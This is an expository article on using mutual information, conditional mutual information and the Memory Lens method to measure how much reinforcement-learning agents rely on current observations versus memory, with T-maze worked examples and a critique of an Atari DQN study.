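# Measuring how much a trained agent relies on observation or memory with mutual information

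## Observations, memory and mutual information

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. The agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and outputs an action. Many agents contain a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. This vector is the agent's memory. Such an agent can choose its action based on its current observation, its memory, or both, and researchers can't tell which from its design. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, so researchers can use it to quantify how much the agent relies on each source.

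The T-maze, which Bakker introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), is a very small setting for studying whether an agent relies on observation or memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and has to walk to a T-shaped junction at the other. The goal is north of the junction in some episodes and south of it in the rest, and the agent cannot observe it. At the start, the agent receives a "road sign", coded as 011 or 110, that indicates the correct turn. Every observation in the corridor is 101, and the observation at the junction is 010 whichever side the goal is on. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. An agent that acts on the last observation alone can therefore do no better than guess. To choose correctly, it has to remember one bit for the length of the corridor, which Bakker varied from 5 to 70 cells.

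Researchers still use the task, often in harder versions. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) allows R possible cues, so the agent must remember log₂ R bits along the corridor, which is one bit for two cues and two bits for four. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) joins many corridors, each starting with a new cue, so the agent must overwrite the old cue as well as retain the new one.

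### Feed-forward and recurrent policies

The T-maze is partially observable, meaning that an observation contains only part of the information about the environment's state. The state consists of the agent's position and the side of the goal. After the first step, the observation does not show the side of the goal or distinguish one corridor cell from another.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) gives the usual formal model of partial observability. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probability of each observation. The history is all observations and actions so far, and a policy maps histories to actions. Under the best policy in the T-maze, the agent walks to the junction while remembering the first observation.

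A history grows with every step, so practical policies work from something shorter. A feed-forward policy uses the current observation oₜ and nothing else. A recurrent policy first updates its hidden state and then draws the action from the result:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ),  aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ)

Here f is the learned update and π(a | hₜ) is the probability of each action given the new hidden state. (Some versions, including the one Lambrechts and colleagues use, also feed the previous action into f.) When an agent solves a T-maze this way, the road sign enters the hidden state at the first step, f copies it forward through the corridor, and at the junction π combines it with the observation 010. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, because training can also produce an f that does not depend on hₜ₋₁, and the recurrent policy then behaves exactly like a feed-forward one.

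The past can also affect what an agent does now through the world outside it. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, describe a robot as a loop: the world determines the sensor state, the sensor state updates the memory, the memory determines the action, and the action changes the world. Deleting the memory gives what they call a reactive controller. The loop remains closed without memory because the world has its own state, which an earlier action can change in a way that affects a later observation.

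### Why the return does not show which source an agent uses

The return is the reward an agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A high return in a memory task does not prove that the agent has a memory. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using a T-maze with a corridor several tiles wide and a tile of grass or sand at its start as the cue. They trained one agent with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, and another with no memory layer. Both reached the correct end with a probability of at least 0.977.

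The second agent, which had no memory, used its position to record the cue. It walked along one side of the corridor after grass and along the other after sand, so by the end it could tell from its surroundings which way to turn. The researchers could establish this only by pushing both agents to the opposite wall halfway through. The LSTM agent still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, while the other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

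Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, found a milder form of the same effect in a grid world. When the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground, a linear agent with 16 weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action did without the path. They measured capacity by the number of learnable weights, not the size of a hidden state, so the result applies only indirectly to recurrent policies. Still, it suggests that an environment can do work we would otherwise credit to the agent.

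An agent can do well without observations or memory. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a game in which four agents learn together and share a reward for predicting one another's actions. Recurrent agents scored 9.97 and feed-forward agents 9.59. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with a recurrent network and 9.23 with a feed-forward one. The agents had learned a fixed joint routine, which made their actions easy to predict.

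A better test is to train a recurrent and a feed-forward policy on the same task and compare their returns, but the gap between them also reflects everything else that affects training. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) hid the velocities of two simulated walking robots from a recurrent agent and gave a memoryless agent the full state. The recurrent agent still scored higher. Its advantage cannot have come from recovering missing information, because the memoryless agent already had all of it. They also found that network width and the number of environment copies run in parallel can change scores considerably.

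The absence of a gap in return is also inconclusive. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared the two kinds of policy in 37 cooperative tasks and found a reliable advantage for recurrent policies in only 16. In the other 21, the hidden state may still influence what the agent does without increasing its return. Return measures how well an agent performs, so a separate measure is needed to capture what its actions depend on.

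### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, here with the symbol ℍ(X) to keep it apart from the hidden state H, is

ℍ(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over the values X can take. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, with natural logarithms it is the nat, and one bit equals about 0.693 nats. A variable with only one possible value has an entropy of zero, a fair coin has one bit, and n equally likely values have log₂ n bits, the most that n values allow. Lambrechts and colleagues, for instance, count 102 non-terminal states in a T-maze with a corridor of length 50. A policy that visits them all equally often faces an entropy of log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. Only one of those bits concerns the side of the goal, and the rest is position.

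The conditional entropy ℍ(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = ℍ(X) − ℍ(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The second form compares the actual joint probabilities of X and Y with those they would have if they were independent. If they are independent, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the mutual information is zero. It is zero only in this case. Swapping X and Y does not change the mutual information, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. For example, if an agent chooses between two actions, its action and hidden state can share at most one bit, however large the hidden state is.

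Conditional mutual information measures what Y adds about X when a third variable Z is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = ℍ(X|Z) − ℍ(X|Y,Z)

For an agent the interesting case is I(H;A|O), the information that the hidden state gives about the action beyond what the observation gives. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, used the same idea with the agent's whole recorded past in the place of H. If their quantity is zero at every time step, the action depends on the current observation alone. The chain rule ties the pieces together:

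I(O,H;A) = I(O;A) + I(H;A|O)

In words, what observation and hidden state jointly reveal about the action equals what the observation reveals, plus what the hidden state adds.

### A worked example

Take a T-maze with a single corridor cell, and record one step in that cell and one at the junction in every rollout, that is, in every recorded run of the fixed policy. Let H be the cue that the agent carries into the step, left or right with equal probability. In the corridor the agent always goes forward. At the junction it turns the way its stored cue indicates nine times out of ten. The joint probabilities are these:

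| Observation | Stored cue | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | left | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | right | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | left | 0 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Junction | right | 0 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Summing each column gives a probability of 0.5 for forward and 0.25 for each turn, so ℍ(A) = 1.5 bits. Given the observation, the action is certain in the corridor, and the two turns are equally likely at the junction. Therefore ℍ(A|O) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, and I(O;A) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

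When the stored cue is also known, the agent chooses between two actions at the junction with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Averaging this with the corridor step gives ℍ(A|O,H) = 0.235 bits, so I(H;A|O) = 0.5 − 0.235 = 0.265 bits. By the chain rule, observation and memory together account for 1.265 of the 1.5 bits. The remaining 0.235 bits come from randomness in the policy.

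The observation's score is almost four times the memory's, although without the memory the agent would earn no more than it would by guessing. This is because the observation determines at every step whether the agent turns, while the memory affects only the junction step, where it determines the direction. A longer corridor makes the contrast much sharper. With 50 corridor steps for each junction step, I(H;A|O) drops to 0.531/51, about 0.01 bits, even though the agent behaves the same way at the junction. The average can therefore be small even when the whole task depends on memory.

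### What processing does to information

If X influences Z only through Y, written X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z) by the data-processing inequality. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that no processing of the outcomes, deterministic or random, can increase the mutual information.

While the agent walks straight ahead in the T-maze, each new observation is 101 and adds nothing about the cue, so the hidden state's information about the cue cannot increase. If the final turn shares 0.53 bits of information with the cue, the hidden state at the junction must contain at least 0.53 bits about the cue. This limit does not apply to Déletang and colleagues' memoryless agent, because its position brings information about the cue back into its observations.

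A recurrent policy draws its action from the updated hidden state hₜ, which already includes information from oₜ. The chain is therefore oₜ → hₜ → aₜ, and by the same inequality, I(H;A) computed from hₜ can never be smaller than I(O;A). In the worked example, an updated hidden state that contains both the observation and the cue would share 1.265 bits with the action, compared with 1 bit for the observation. I(H;A) could also be high for a policy that doesn't use its past. Conditioning on the observation removes the observation's contribution.

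### From known probabilities to rollouts

Mutual information suits this problem better than simpler measures of association because neural networks rarely respond linearly to their inputs. If a sensor reads −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and an agent moves whenever the reading is not 0, the correlation between reading and movement is zero, but their mutual information is 0.918 bits, the full entropy of the action. Rescaling a variable or recoding it in any other reversible way also leaves mutual information unchanged, which helps with hidden states because a network's units have no natural scale.

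The joint probabilities in the table depend on both the policy and the environment, and an analyst usually has to estimate them from rollouts. When O, H and A each take only a few discrete values, counting how often each combination occurs is enough. But a hidden state is typically a vector of continuous numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so most counts would be one. In that case, researchers use estimators based on the distances between neighbouring data points. With any estimator, the result describes the policy only in the situations the rollouts cover. As the example showed, the same agent yields a different number in a longer corridor.

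## Which quantities separate sensory input from memory

The chain rule splits what observation and hidden state jointly reveal about the action into two terms. Tessera and colleagues use both to examine trained agents and give each a normalised form:

Observation-action relevance: I(O;A), normalised as I(O;A) / ℍ(A)

History-action relevance: I(H;A|O), normalised as I(H;A|O) / ℍ(A|O)

Both normalised forms lie between 0 and 1 when the actions are discrete. Normalised observation-action relevance is the share of the uncertainty about the action that the observation removes. Normalised history-action relevance is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the hidden state removes. In the T-maze with one corridor cell, the two values are 1/1.5 = 0.67 and 0.265/0.5 = 0.53.

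Multiplying the fractions that these two shares leave unexplained gives 0.33 × 0.47 = 0.16, the fraction of the action's entropy that neither source explains (0.235 of 1.5 bits). Adding the shares would not give a useful quantity, because they have different denominators.

Normalising also removes the effect of corridor length on the memory score. With 50 corridor steps for each junction step, history-action relevance falls to about 0.01 bits. The uncertainty about the action given the observation, ℍ(A|O), shrinks by the same factor, so the normalised memory score stays at 0.53. But the observation's normalised score rises from 0.67 to 0.88, although the agent behaves the same way at the junction.

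The observation term has been used for longer in settings where the agent receives the full state S. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls I(A;S) "policy complexity" and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward during training, so that the agent responds to the state only where doing so raises the reward by more than the penalty. These settings need no memory term because the current state already contains everything relevant to the decision.

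### What the memory term covers

History-action relevance measures information in the agent's hidden state rather than in its whole past. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) relates the two for robot policies that imitate an expert. By the chain rule, the information that the past gives about the expert's action, beyond the current observation, is the sum of what the memory keeps and what it discards. When the action is the agent's own, the discarded part is zero, provided that the past can affect the action only through the hidden state. History-action relevance then equals the information that the entire past gives about the action beyond the current observation.

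History-action relevance covers only the current action. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* describes a task in which an early cue determines two independent binary choices, one for a later grasp and one for a later placement. Right after the cue, every expert waits in the same way, so memory provides no information about the current action and history-action relevance is zero. A recurrent policy must still hold 2 bits at that point, then 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. A low score at one time step is therefore not evidence that the hidden state is empty.

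### Four one-bit agents

The two raw terms add up to I(O,H;A), which cannot exceed ℍ(A). This total is the same whichever source comes first, but the split is not:

I(O,H;A) = I(O;A) + I(H;A|O) = I(H;A) + I(O;A|H)

Four very small agents show how much this matters. Each receives a one-bit observation O, carries one bit M into the step as its hidden state, and outputs a one-bit action A. O and M are each fair coin flips. They are independent for the first three agents. For the fourth, M always equals O, and the policy reads only M. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. All values are in bits.

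| Rule | Observation first: O | then M | Memory first: M | then O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = O | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = O XOR M | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A = M, with M a copy of O | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "observation first" columns contain the two relevance measures. For A = O and A = M, their values are as expected and stay the same when memory is counted first.

The XOR agent scores 0 for observation and 1 for memory, exactly like the agent that ignores its observation. Given O alone, both actions are equally likely, because M determines whether the agent repeats the observed bit or reverses it. Once O is known, M determines the action. The measures therefore make this agent look as if it relies only on memory, even though it needs its observation for every action. If memory is counted first, the agent looks purely reactive.

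James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, worked through the same arithmetic for two time series, one of which is the XOR of both series' previous values. They were examining transfer entropy, a popular measure of information flow with the same conditional form as history-action relevance. They found that either series gives 0 bits by itself and 1 bit once the other is known, and concluded that the bit can't be attributed to either one alone. They argue that people mistake conditioning for subtraction. I(H;A|O) measures what memory tells us about the action when we also know the observation. This can be more than memory tells us alone, so it isn't what remains of memory's influence after removing the observation's.

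The scores mislead in the opposite direction for the agent whose memory copies its observation. If a T-maze shows the road sign again at the junction and the agent still turns according to its stored cue, it scores 1 for observation and 0 for memory. It looks purely reactive, although its policy reads only the memory. No statistic computed from O, M and A could distinguish it from the agent with A = O if that agent also stored a copy, because all three bits agree at every step in both cases. Telling them apart would require changing one of the bits and recording what the agent does.

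The order in which the inputs are counted also affects rules less extreme than XOR. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tabulated both terms for all 16 rules that turn two bits into one. Ten of the rules depend on both inputs. For two of these, XOR and its negation, the whole bit is assigned to the input counted second. The other eight are variants of AND and OR, whose output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The input counted first is assigned 0.31 bits and the other 0.5, although both matter equally. An agent that acts only when O and M are both 1 therefore appears to rely more on memory, but only because the observation was counted first.

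The four agents correspond closely to a classification in *Modes of Information Flow* (2018), which distinguishes intrinsic dependence (a copy of one source), shared dependence (either source alone is enough) and synergistic dependence (XOR). I(O;A) combines intrinsic and shared dependence, and I(H;A|O) combines intrinsic and synergistic dependence. Separating these requires further definitions, and James and colleagues noted that none was widely accepted.

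Counting the observation first is still useful because a positive I(H;A|O) means that the action depends on something the current observation does not contain, which is what people usually want to know about a recurrent policy. A value of zero does not mean that the agent ignores its memory, because the copying agent scores zero and uses its memory all the time.

### The hidden state before and after the update

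In the table, M is the hidden state as it enters the step, hₜ₋₁. The policy draws its action from the updated state hₜ, so a researcher who records rollouts can save either vector. For history-action relevance the choice makes no difference to the true value. The proof needs only the uncertainty about the action that remains in each case:

ℍ(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ₋₁) = ℍ(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ₋₁, hₜ) = ℍ(aₜ | hₜ) = ℍ(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ)

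The first step holds because oₜ and hₜ₋₁ determine hₜ, so adding hₜ tells us nothing new. The other two hold because the policy draws the action from hₜ alone, which makes oₜ and hₜ₋₁ irrelevant once hₜ is known. Subtracting the two ends from ℍ(aₜ | oₜ) gives

I(hₜ₋₁; aₜ | oₜ) = I(hₜ; aₜ | oₜ)

This assumes that the update is deterministic and that all of its inputs are recorded. If the network also receives its previous action, hₜ can contain information that oₜ and hₜ₋₁ lack, so the value computed from hₜ may be larger than the one computed from oₜ and hₜ₋₁. The simplest fix is to treat the previous action as part of the observation.

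Without conditioning, the hidden states before and after the update can give very different results. For the agent with A = O, the hidden state before the update is an independent coin flip, so I(hₜ₋₁;aₜ) = 0. The updated state has to contain the observed bit, since the policy has no other source for it, so I(hₜ;aₜ) = 1. In the one-cell T-maze, I(H;A) is 0.265 bits before the update, compared with the 1.265 bits found earlier for the updated state. Anyone who reports I(H;A) therefore has to specify which hidden state they used.

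The updated state causes another problem when memory comes first in the count. Because the action depends on nothing but hₜ,

I(oₜ; aₜ | hₜ) = 0

for every such policy, including one that forgets its past completely. All the information would go to the "memory" and none to the observation. This zero reflects where the network puts its inputs and says nothing about what the agent has learned. A researcher who wants to know what the observation adds to memory should use hₜ₋₁, for which the question makes sense. (Some networks also pass the observation to the policy directly, around the recurrent layer. The action then depends on oₜ and hₜ together, and I(oₜ;aₜ|hₜ) can be positive.)

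### Why a feed-forward policy must score zero

A feed-forward policy has no hidden state, so Tessera and colleagues measure its history-action relevance using a window of the most recent past observations instead. The PyPI page for their software package, *dec pomdp diagnostics*, gives a default window length of three steps.

Whatever the stand-in, the true value is zero. A feed-forward policy assigns each action the probability π(a|o), and this stays the same whichever past H preceded the observation. Hence ℍ(A|O,H) = ℍ(A|O), and

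I(H;A|O) = ℍ(A|O) − ℍ(A|O,H) = 0

Past observations may still predict the action very well. A robot's position a moment ago strongly predicts its current position, and therefore the policy's action, which makes I(H;A) large. Conditioning on the current observation removes all the predictive information that comes through the current position.

Researchers can check their estimates on a feed-forward policy, because they know the correct value in that case. Tessera and colleagues, for instance, report positive estimates for their feed-forward policies, and these estimates cannot reflect memory. The example on the package's page, which uses random observations and random actions, also returns a normalised value of 0.043, although the true value is 0.

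Whether history-action relevance is zero depends on what counts as the observation, O. The Atari agents that Dann and colleagues studied have a feed-forward network that receives the last four frames of the game. Their history-action relevance is zero if O is all four frames, but it can be positive if O is only the latest frame, because the other three then count as memory. Either choice is valid, but comparisons between agents should use the same one throughout.

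### Random actions and normalisation

The chain rule leaves a remainder, which is the randomness of the policy itself:

ℍ(A) = I(O;A) + I(H;A|O) + ℍ(A|O,H)

Many trained policies sample actions from learned probabilities, and others add random actions on purpose. This randomness lowers the scores even if the agent remembers just as much. Dann and colleagues' agents take a uniformly random action 5% of the time. If the one-bit agent with A = M did this, its action would differ from M in 2.5% of steps, and its history-action relevance would drop from 1 bit to 0.83. With fully random actions, it would drop to zero, whatever the hidden state contained. The normalised score drops by the same amount in this example, because ℍ(A|O) is still 1 bit.

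A deterministic policy has no remainder, so the mutual information between state and action equals the entropy of the actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this equality and estimates the entropy from action frequencies over 50 episodes. For a deterministic recurrent policy, the action entropy gives the sum of the two relevance terms but not the value of each.

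Determinism also makes the normalised memory score close to useless. If observation and hidden state together determine the action, then I(H;A|O) = ℍ(A|O), and the ratio is 1 whenever the observation leaves any uncertainty about the action. If the T-maze agent always turned the way its cue indicates, with 50 corridor steps per junction step, its raw score would be 0.02 bits and its normalised score would be 1. An agent that used its memory at every step could not get a higher normalised score. If the observation leaves no uncertainty, the ratio is 0/0, as it is for the one-bit agent with A = O and for the one whose memory copies its observation.

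Near this limit, the ratio is defined but very sensitive to estimation error. In the long T-maze, ℍ(A|O) is 0.02 bits, so an error of 0.01 bits, which hardly matters on the raw scale, changes the normalised score by about 0.5. Observation-action relevance has the same problem when an agent almost always takes the same action, because ℍ(A) is then close to zero. Tessera and colleagues leave some table entries undefined for this reason, describing the action entropy as "degenerate". It seems sensible to report the raw value and the denominator next to any normalised score.

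Continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, raise a more basic difficulty because their entropy depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. A torque spread evenly over a range of width 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, while one spread evenly over a range of width ½ has an entropy of −1 bit. Mutual information does not depend on the unit, but ℍ(A) is no longer its ceiling, so dividing it by the entropy does not give a share.

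### Using the policy's known probabilities

So far all the entropies might have to come from data. One of them does not, because the policy is a program that computes the probability of each action before it draws one. If the researcher saves these probabilities at each of the N recorded steps, the remainder is just their average entropy:

ℍ(A|O,H) ≈ (1/N) Σₜ ℍ(π(·|hₜ))

This does not require estimating the distribution of the hidden states, no matter how many units the network has. If the agent adds random actions at a known rate, the saved action probabilities have to account for them.

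With a small set of discrete actions, ℍ(A) is also easy to compute by averaging the saved action probabilities over all steps and taking the entropy of the result. Subtracting ℍ(A|O,H) from ℍ(A) gives I(O,H;A), the total information the action carries about both sources. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) computes the information in a policy this way for agents that receive the full state, and notes that only the overall distribution of actions then needs to be approximated.

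What remains is the split, and for that one needs ℍ(A|O), or equivalently p(a|o), the probability of each action when only the observation is known. *Divide-and-Remember* writes the memory term in a form that makes its role clear:

I(H;A|O) = average of D( π(·|hₜ) ‖ p(·|oₜ) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The formula compares what the agent is about to do with what one would predict from its observation alone.

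At the T-maze junction, the agent turns left with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its cue. Averaged over both cues, p(left | junction) is 0.5, and the divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.531 bits. In the corridor, both distributions assign probability 1 to "forward", so the divergence is zero. The average over the two steps is 0.265 bits, as before. Unlike the average, the divergence gives a separate value for each step.

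When observations are continuous, hardly any two steps share the same one, and the researcher has to approximate p(a|o), for example by training a memoryless model q(a|o) to predict the agent's actions. Putting q in place of p changes the result in a known direction:

average of D( π(·|hₜ) ‖ q(·|oₜ) ) = I(H;A|O) + average of D( p(·|oₜ) ‖ q(·|oₜ) )

The last term is never negative, so on fresh rollouts a poor model makes the memory score too high on average. The total I(O,H;A) does not depend on q, so subtracting the memory score from it gives an observation-action relevance that is too low by the same amount. A poor model of the observation therefore makes a reactive agent look as if it relied on memory.

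Tessera and colleagues' package also has to estimate the policy's randomness from samples, because its inputs are observations, hidden states and the actions the agent took, without their probabilities. The software therefore works on rollouts from any source, including ones where nobody saved the probabilities, but it doesn't use the exact quantity that the policy had already computed.

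## Measuring memory use from behaviour alone

Measuring history-action relevance from the hidden state requires access to the network. Dann and colleagues designed Memory Lens for cases where only the agent's behaviour is available. The method needs a record of the agent's observation, action and reward at each step, so in principle it also works for animals and people.

### Looking one step further back at a time

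Write zₜ = (oₜ, aₜ, rₜ) for the observation, action and reward at step t. Memory Lens estimates a series of terms:

M₀ = I(aₜ; oₜ)

M₁ = I(aₜ; zₜ₋₁ | oₜ)

M₂ = I(aₜ; zₜ₋₂ | oₜ, zₜ₋₁)

and so on, back to the first step. M₀ is observation-action relevance. Each later term is the extra information about the action that an observer gains by looking one step further back. By the chain rule, M₁ + M₂ + … adds up to the information that the whole recorded past gives about the action beyond the current observation.

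In one example, a T-maze has three corridor cells between the road sign and the junction, and the agent turns the way the sign indicated nine times out of ten. At the junction, M₀ is zero because the observation there is always the same. M₁, M₂ and M₃ are also zero because the corridor steps look the same in every episode. M₄, which reaches back to the road sign, is 0.531 bits.

The terms show how far back an observer has to look, which may not be when the agent stored the information. If the last corridor cell showed the road sign again, M₁ would be 0.531 bits and M₄ would be zero, even if the agent still relied on the first sign. Past actions can have the same effect because they often reveal what the agent observed earlier.

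### Estimating the terms from counts

Let wᵢ stand for the current observation together with the i steps before it, so that w₀ is just oₜ. Each memory term is then a combination of four entropies:

Mᵢ = [ℍ(aₜ, wᵢ₋₁) − ℍ(wᵢ₋₁)] − [ℍ(aₜ, wᵢ) − ℍ(wᵢ)]

The first bracket is the uncertainty about the action when the observer looks i−1 steps back, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer looks i steps back.

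Dann and colleagues assume that observations, actions and rewards take finitely many values, which makes it possible to estimate each entropy by counting. If value j occurs nⱼ times among N samples, the simplest estimate uses the frequencies nⱼ/N as probabilities. In nats, this gives

ℍ ≈ ln N − (1/N) Σ nⱼ ln nⱼ

On average, this entropy estimate is too low, because a random sample tends to be less evenly spread than its source. For example, two tosses of a fair coin show the same face half the time. The estimate is then 0 bits, and otherwise it is 1 bit, so it averages 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

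Entropy estimated from N samples of a variable with K possible values is too low by about (K−1)/2N nats (Nowozin, 2012, *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction*). This error is largest for the combination of the action and the longer history, which has the most possible values. Mᵢ subtracts the entropy of that combination, so the memory terms tend to come out too high. With 4 actions, 100 possible observations, 100 possible previous steps and 100,000 samples, the formula gives an excess of roughly 0.2 bits in M₁, even for an agent with no memory.

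Dann and colleagues therefore used a correction by Grassberger, in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings*, which replaces the logarithm of each count with a slightly different function G:

ℍ ≈ ln N − (1/N) Σ nⱼ G(nⱼ)

G(1) is −1.27, G(2) and G(3) are 0.73, and G(4) and G(5) are 1.40. For large counts G(n) is close to ln n, so the correction mainly affects rare values. A value that occurs only once now raises the estimate, which is sensible because many one-off values are a sign that others have not yet appeared. Grassberger showed that the remaining error is negligible if every value is expected to occur more than about five times. When the average count per possible value is far below one, the error can be very large.

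The formula printed in the Memory Lens paper lacks the factor nⱼ in front of G. Without it, the formula gives an entropy of almost ln N, instead of zero, for a variable that never changes. The omission is probably a misprint, since Dann and colleagues report very similar results with other estimators.

### A lower bound on the number of memory states

Suppose an agent's memory can be in one of K states, and that a fixed rule updates it at each step from its previous state and the latest observation, action and reward. Many different agents could produce the same behaviour, some with more memory than they need. Dann and colleagues define the memory capacity C of a policy as the smallest K that is enough to reproduce it. Their theorem is that at every time step

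M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₜ₋₁ ≤ log C

To see why, consider any agent with this behaviour, and let y be its memory state before the current step. The past can affect the action only through y, so once y and the current observation are known, the rest of the past gives no further information about the action. The sum on the left therefore equals I(aₜ; y | oₜ). This cannot exceed the entropy of y, which is at most log K if y has K possible values. The bound holds for every agent with this behaviour, including the one with the fewest memory states.

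In the T-maze above, the sum at the junction is 0.531 bits, so the agent needs at least 2^0.531 ≈ 1.4 states. The number of states must be whole, so the agent needs at least two, which is enough to store the direction of the turn.

Like history-action relevance, the bound covers only the current action, so it can be far too low. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* includes a memory chain task, in which the agent sees several bits, waits, and must then report one of them. With three bits, the agent needs eight memory states during the wait, according to the paper's calculation. The sum of the memory terms never exceeds one bit, so the Memory Lens bound guarantees only that the agent needs two states.

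Dann and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for selected steps, which helps when an agent relies on its memory only occasionally. For example, an agent might always choose correctly in a T-maze where four equally likely signs each require a different action at the junction. Averaged over 50 corridor steps and one junction step, the memory terms add up to 2/51 ≈ 0.04 bits, which shows only that the agent needs more than one state. If the researcher uses only the junction steps, the terms add up to 2 bits, which shows that the agent needs at least four states. The researcher must be able to identify the selected steps from the current observation and the past, without looking at the action.

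All of this applies to the true values of the memory terms. An estimate from a finite recording can be higher than the true value, so it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### The Atari experiment

In 2016, Dann and colleagues tested the method on deep Q-networks (DQN), then a leading approach to Atari games. A DQN estimates the future reward of each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained one policy on each of 49 games for 50 million time steps. Every policy received the last four frames as 84 × 84 pixel greyscale images, and the researchers counted the three older frames as memory.

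They then recorded 10,000 episodes per policy, each up to 10,000 steps long, and pooled the steps from all episodes of the same game. For each policy they plotted M₀ to M₃, leaving out any value that failed a significance test. The policies differed sharply in how much they used the earlier frames, although all had access to the same number of frames. They did not investigate what distinguished the games with high memory use, or whether high memory use was associated with higher scores.

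The design also allows a check that the paper does not report. These policies cannot see anything older than the fourth frame, so the true values of M₄ and all later terms are zero. A clearly positive estimate of M₄ would have revealed an error in the method.

### When almost every screen is unique

A screen of 7,056 grey pixels has finitely many possible values, as the method requires, but far more than any recording could cover. Dann and colleagues do not explain how they turned screens into countable values, or whether they compared them pixel by pixel. This matters because the estimates break down when screens rarely repeat.

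If no screen occurs twice, every combination of screen and action also occurs only once, so the estimates of ℍ(oₜ) and ℍ(aₜ, oₜ) are the same. They cancel, so M₀ equals the full entropy of the action. All the memory terms are zero for the same reason. Every agent therefore looks purely reactive, including one that relies on memory or acts at random. Grassberger's correction doesn't help, because it adds the same 1.27 nats to both entropies.

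A different error occurs when single screens repeat often but almost never with the same previous step. The estimate of M₁ then includes all the uncertainty that the current screen leaves about the action, including the policy's own randomness. For example, a purely reactive agent that picks one of its four actions at random 5% of the time has a true M₁ of zero, but the estimate would be 0.29 bits. The significance test should reject this value, because it repeats the calculation with randomly resampled actions, which would give an even higher estimate. But the test doesn't correct the size of the values that pass.

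Atari screens repeat because the emulator of that period contained no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes it as fully deterministic, with every game starting in the same state. The recorded games could differ only through the agent's random actions. If 5% of actions were random, about 59 of 10,000 games would have had no random action after 100 steps, and about one after 180. Later screens could repeat only if games returned to the same state through different sequences of actions.

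How often this happens depends heavily on the game. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that stores its past experiences and looks for exact matches. It found them about 60% of the time in Q\*bert, 50% in Ms. Pac-Man and 45% in Space Invaders, but only about 10% in Frostbite and River Raid, and less than 0.1% in three-dimensional mazes. This agent chose actions at random only 0.5% of the time, so the DQN recordings may have contained fewer repeats. If Dann and colleagues counted exact screens, some of the difference they found between games could reflect how often screens repeated rather than how much the policies used earlier frames.

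Simplifying the screens before counting would produce more repeats, but it can make M₁ positive for an agent that uses only the current screen. This happens when the simplified screen omits something the agent reacts to, such as a ball, because the previous action still gives information about where the ball is. The lower bound also no longer holds in this case, since its proof requires the observer to know everything the agent currently observes.

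### Recorded history or hidden state

If the recorded past determines the hidden state, the memory terms add up to history-action relevance. The two approaches then differ only in what a researcher has to record and estimate.

A recorded history gets longer with every step. With a window of three earlier steps, Memory Lens would find no memory in a T-maze with a 50-cell corridor, because the road sign lies outside the window. Extending the window to include the sign would require counting 50-step histories, nearly all of which are unique in most environments. A hidden state has a fixed size and can encode the sign however long ago the agent saw it, but its continuous values hardly ever repeat either.

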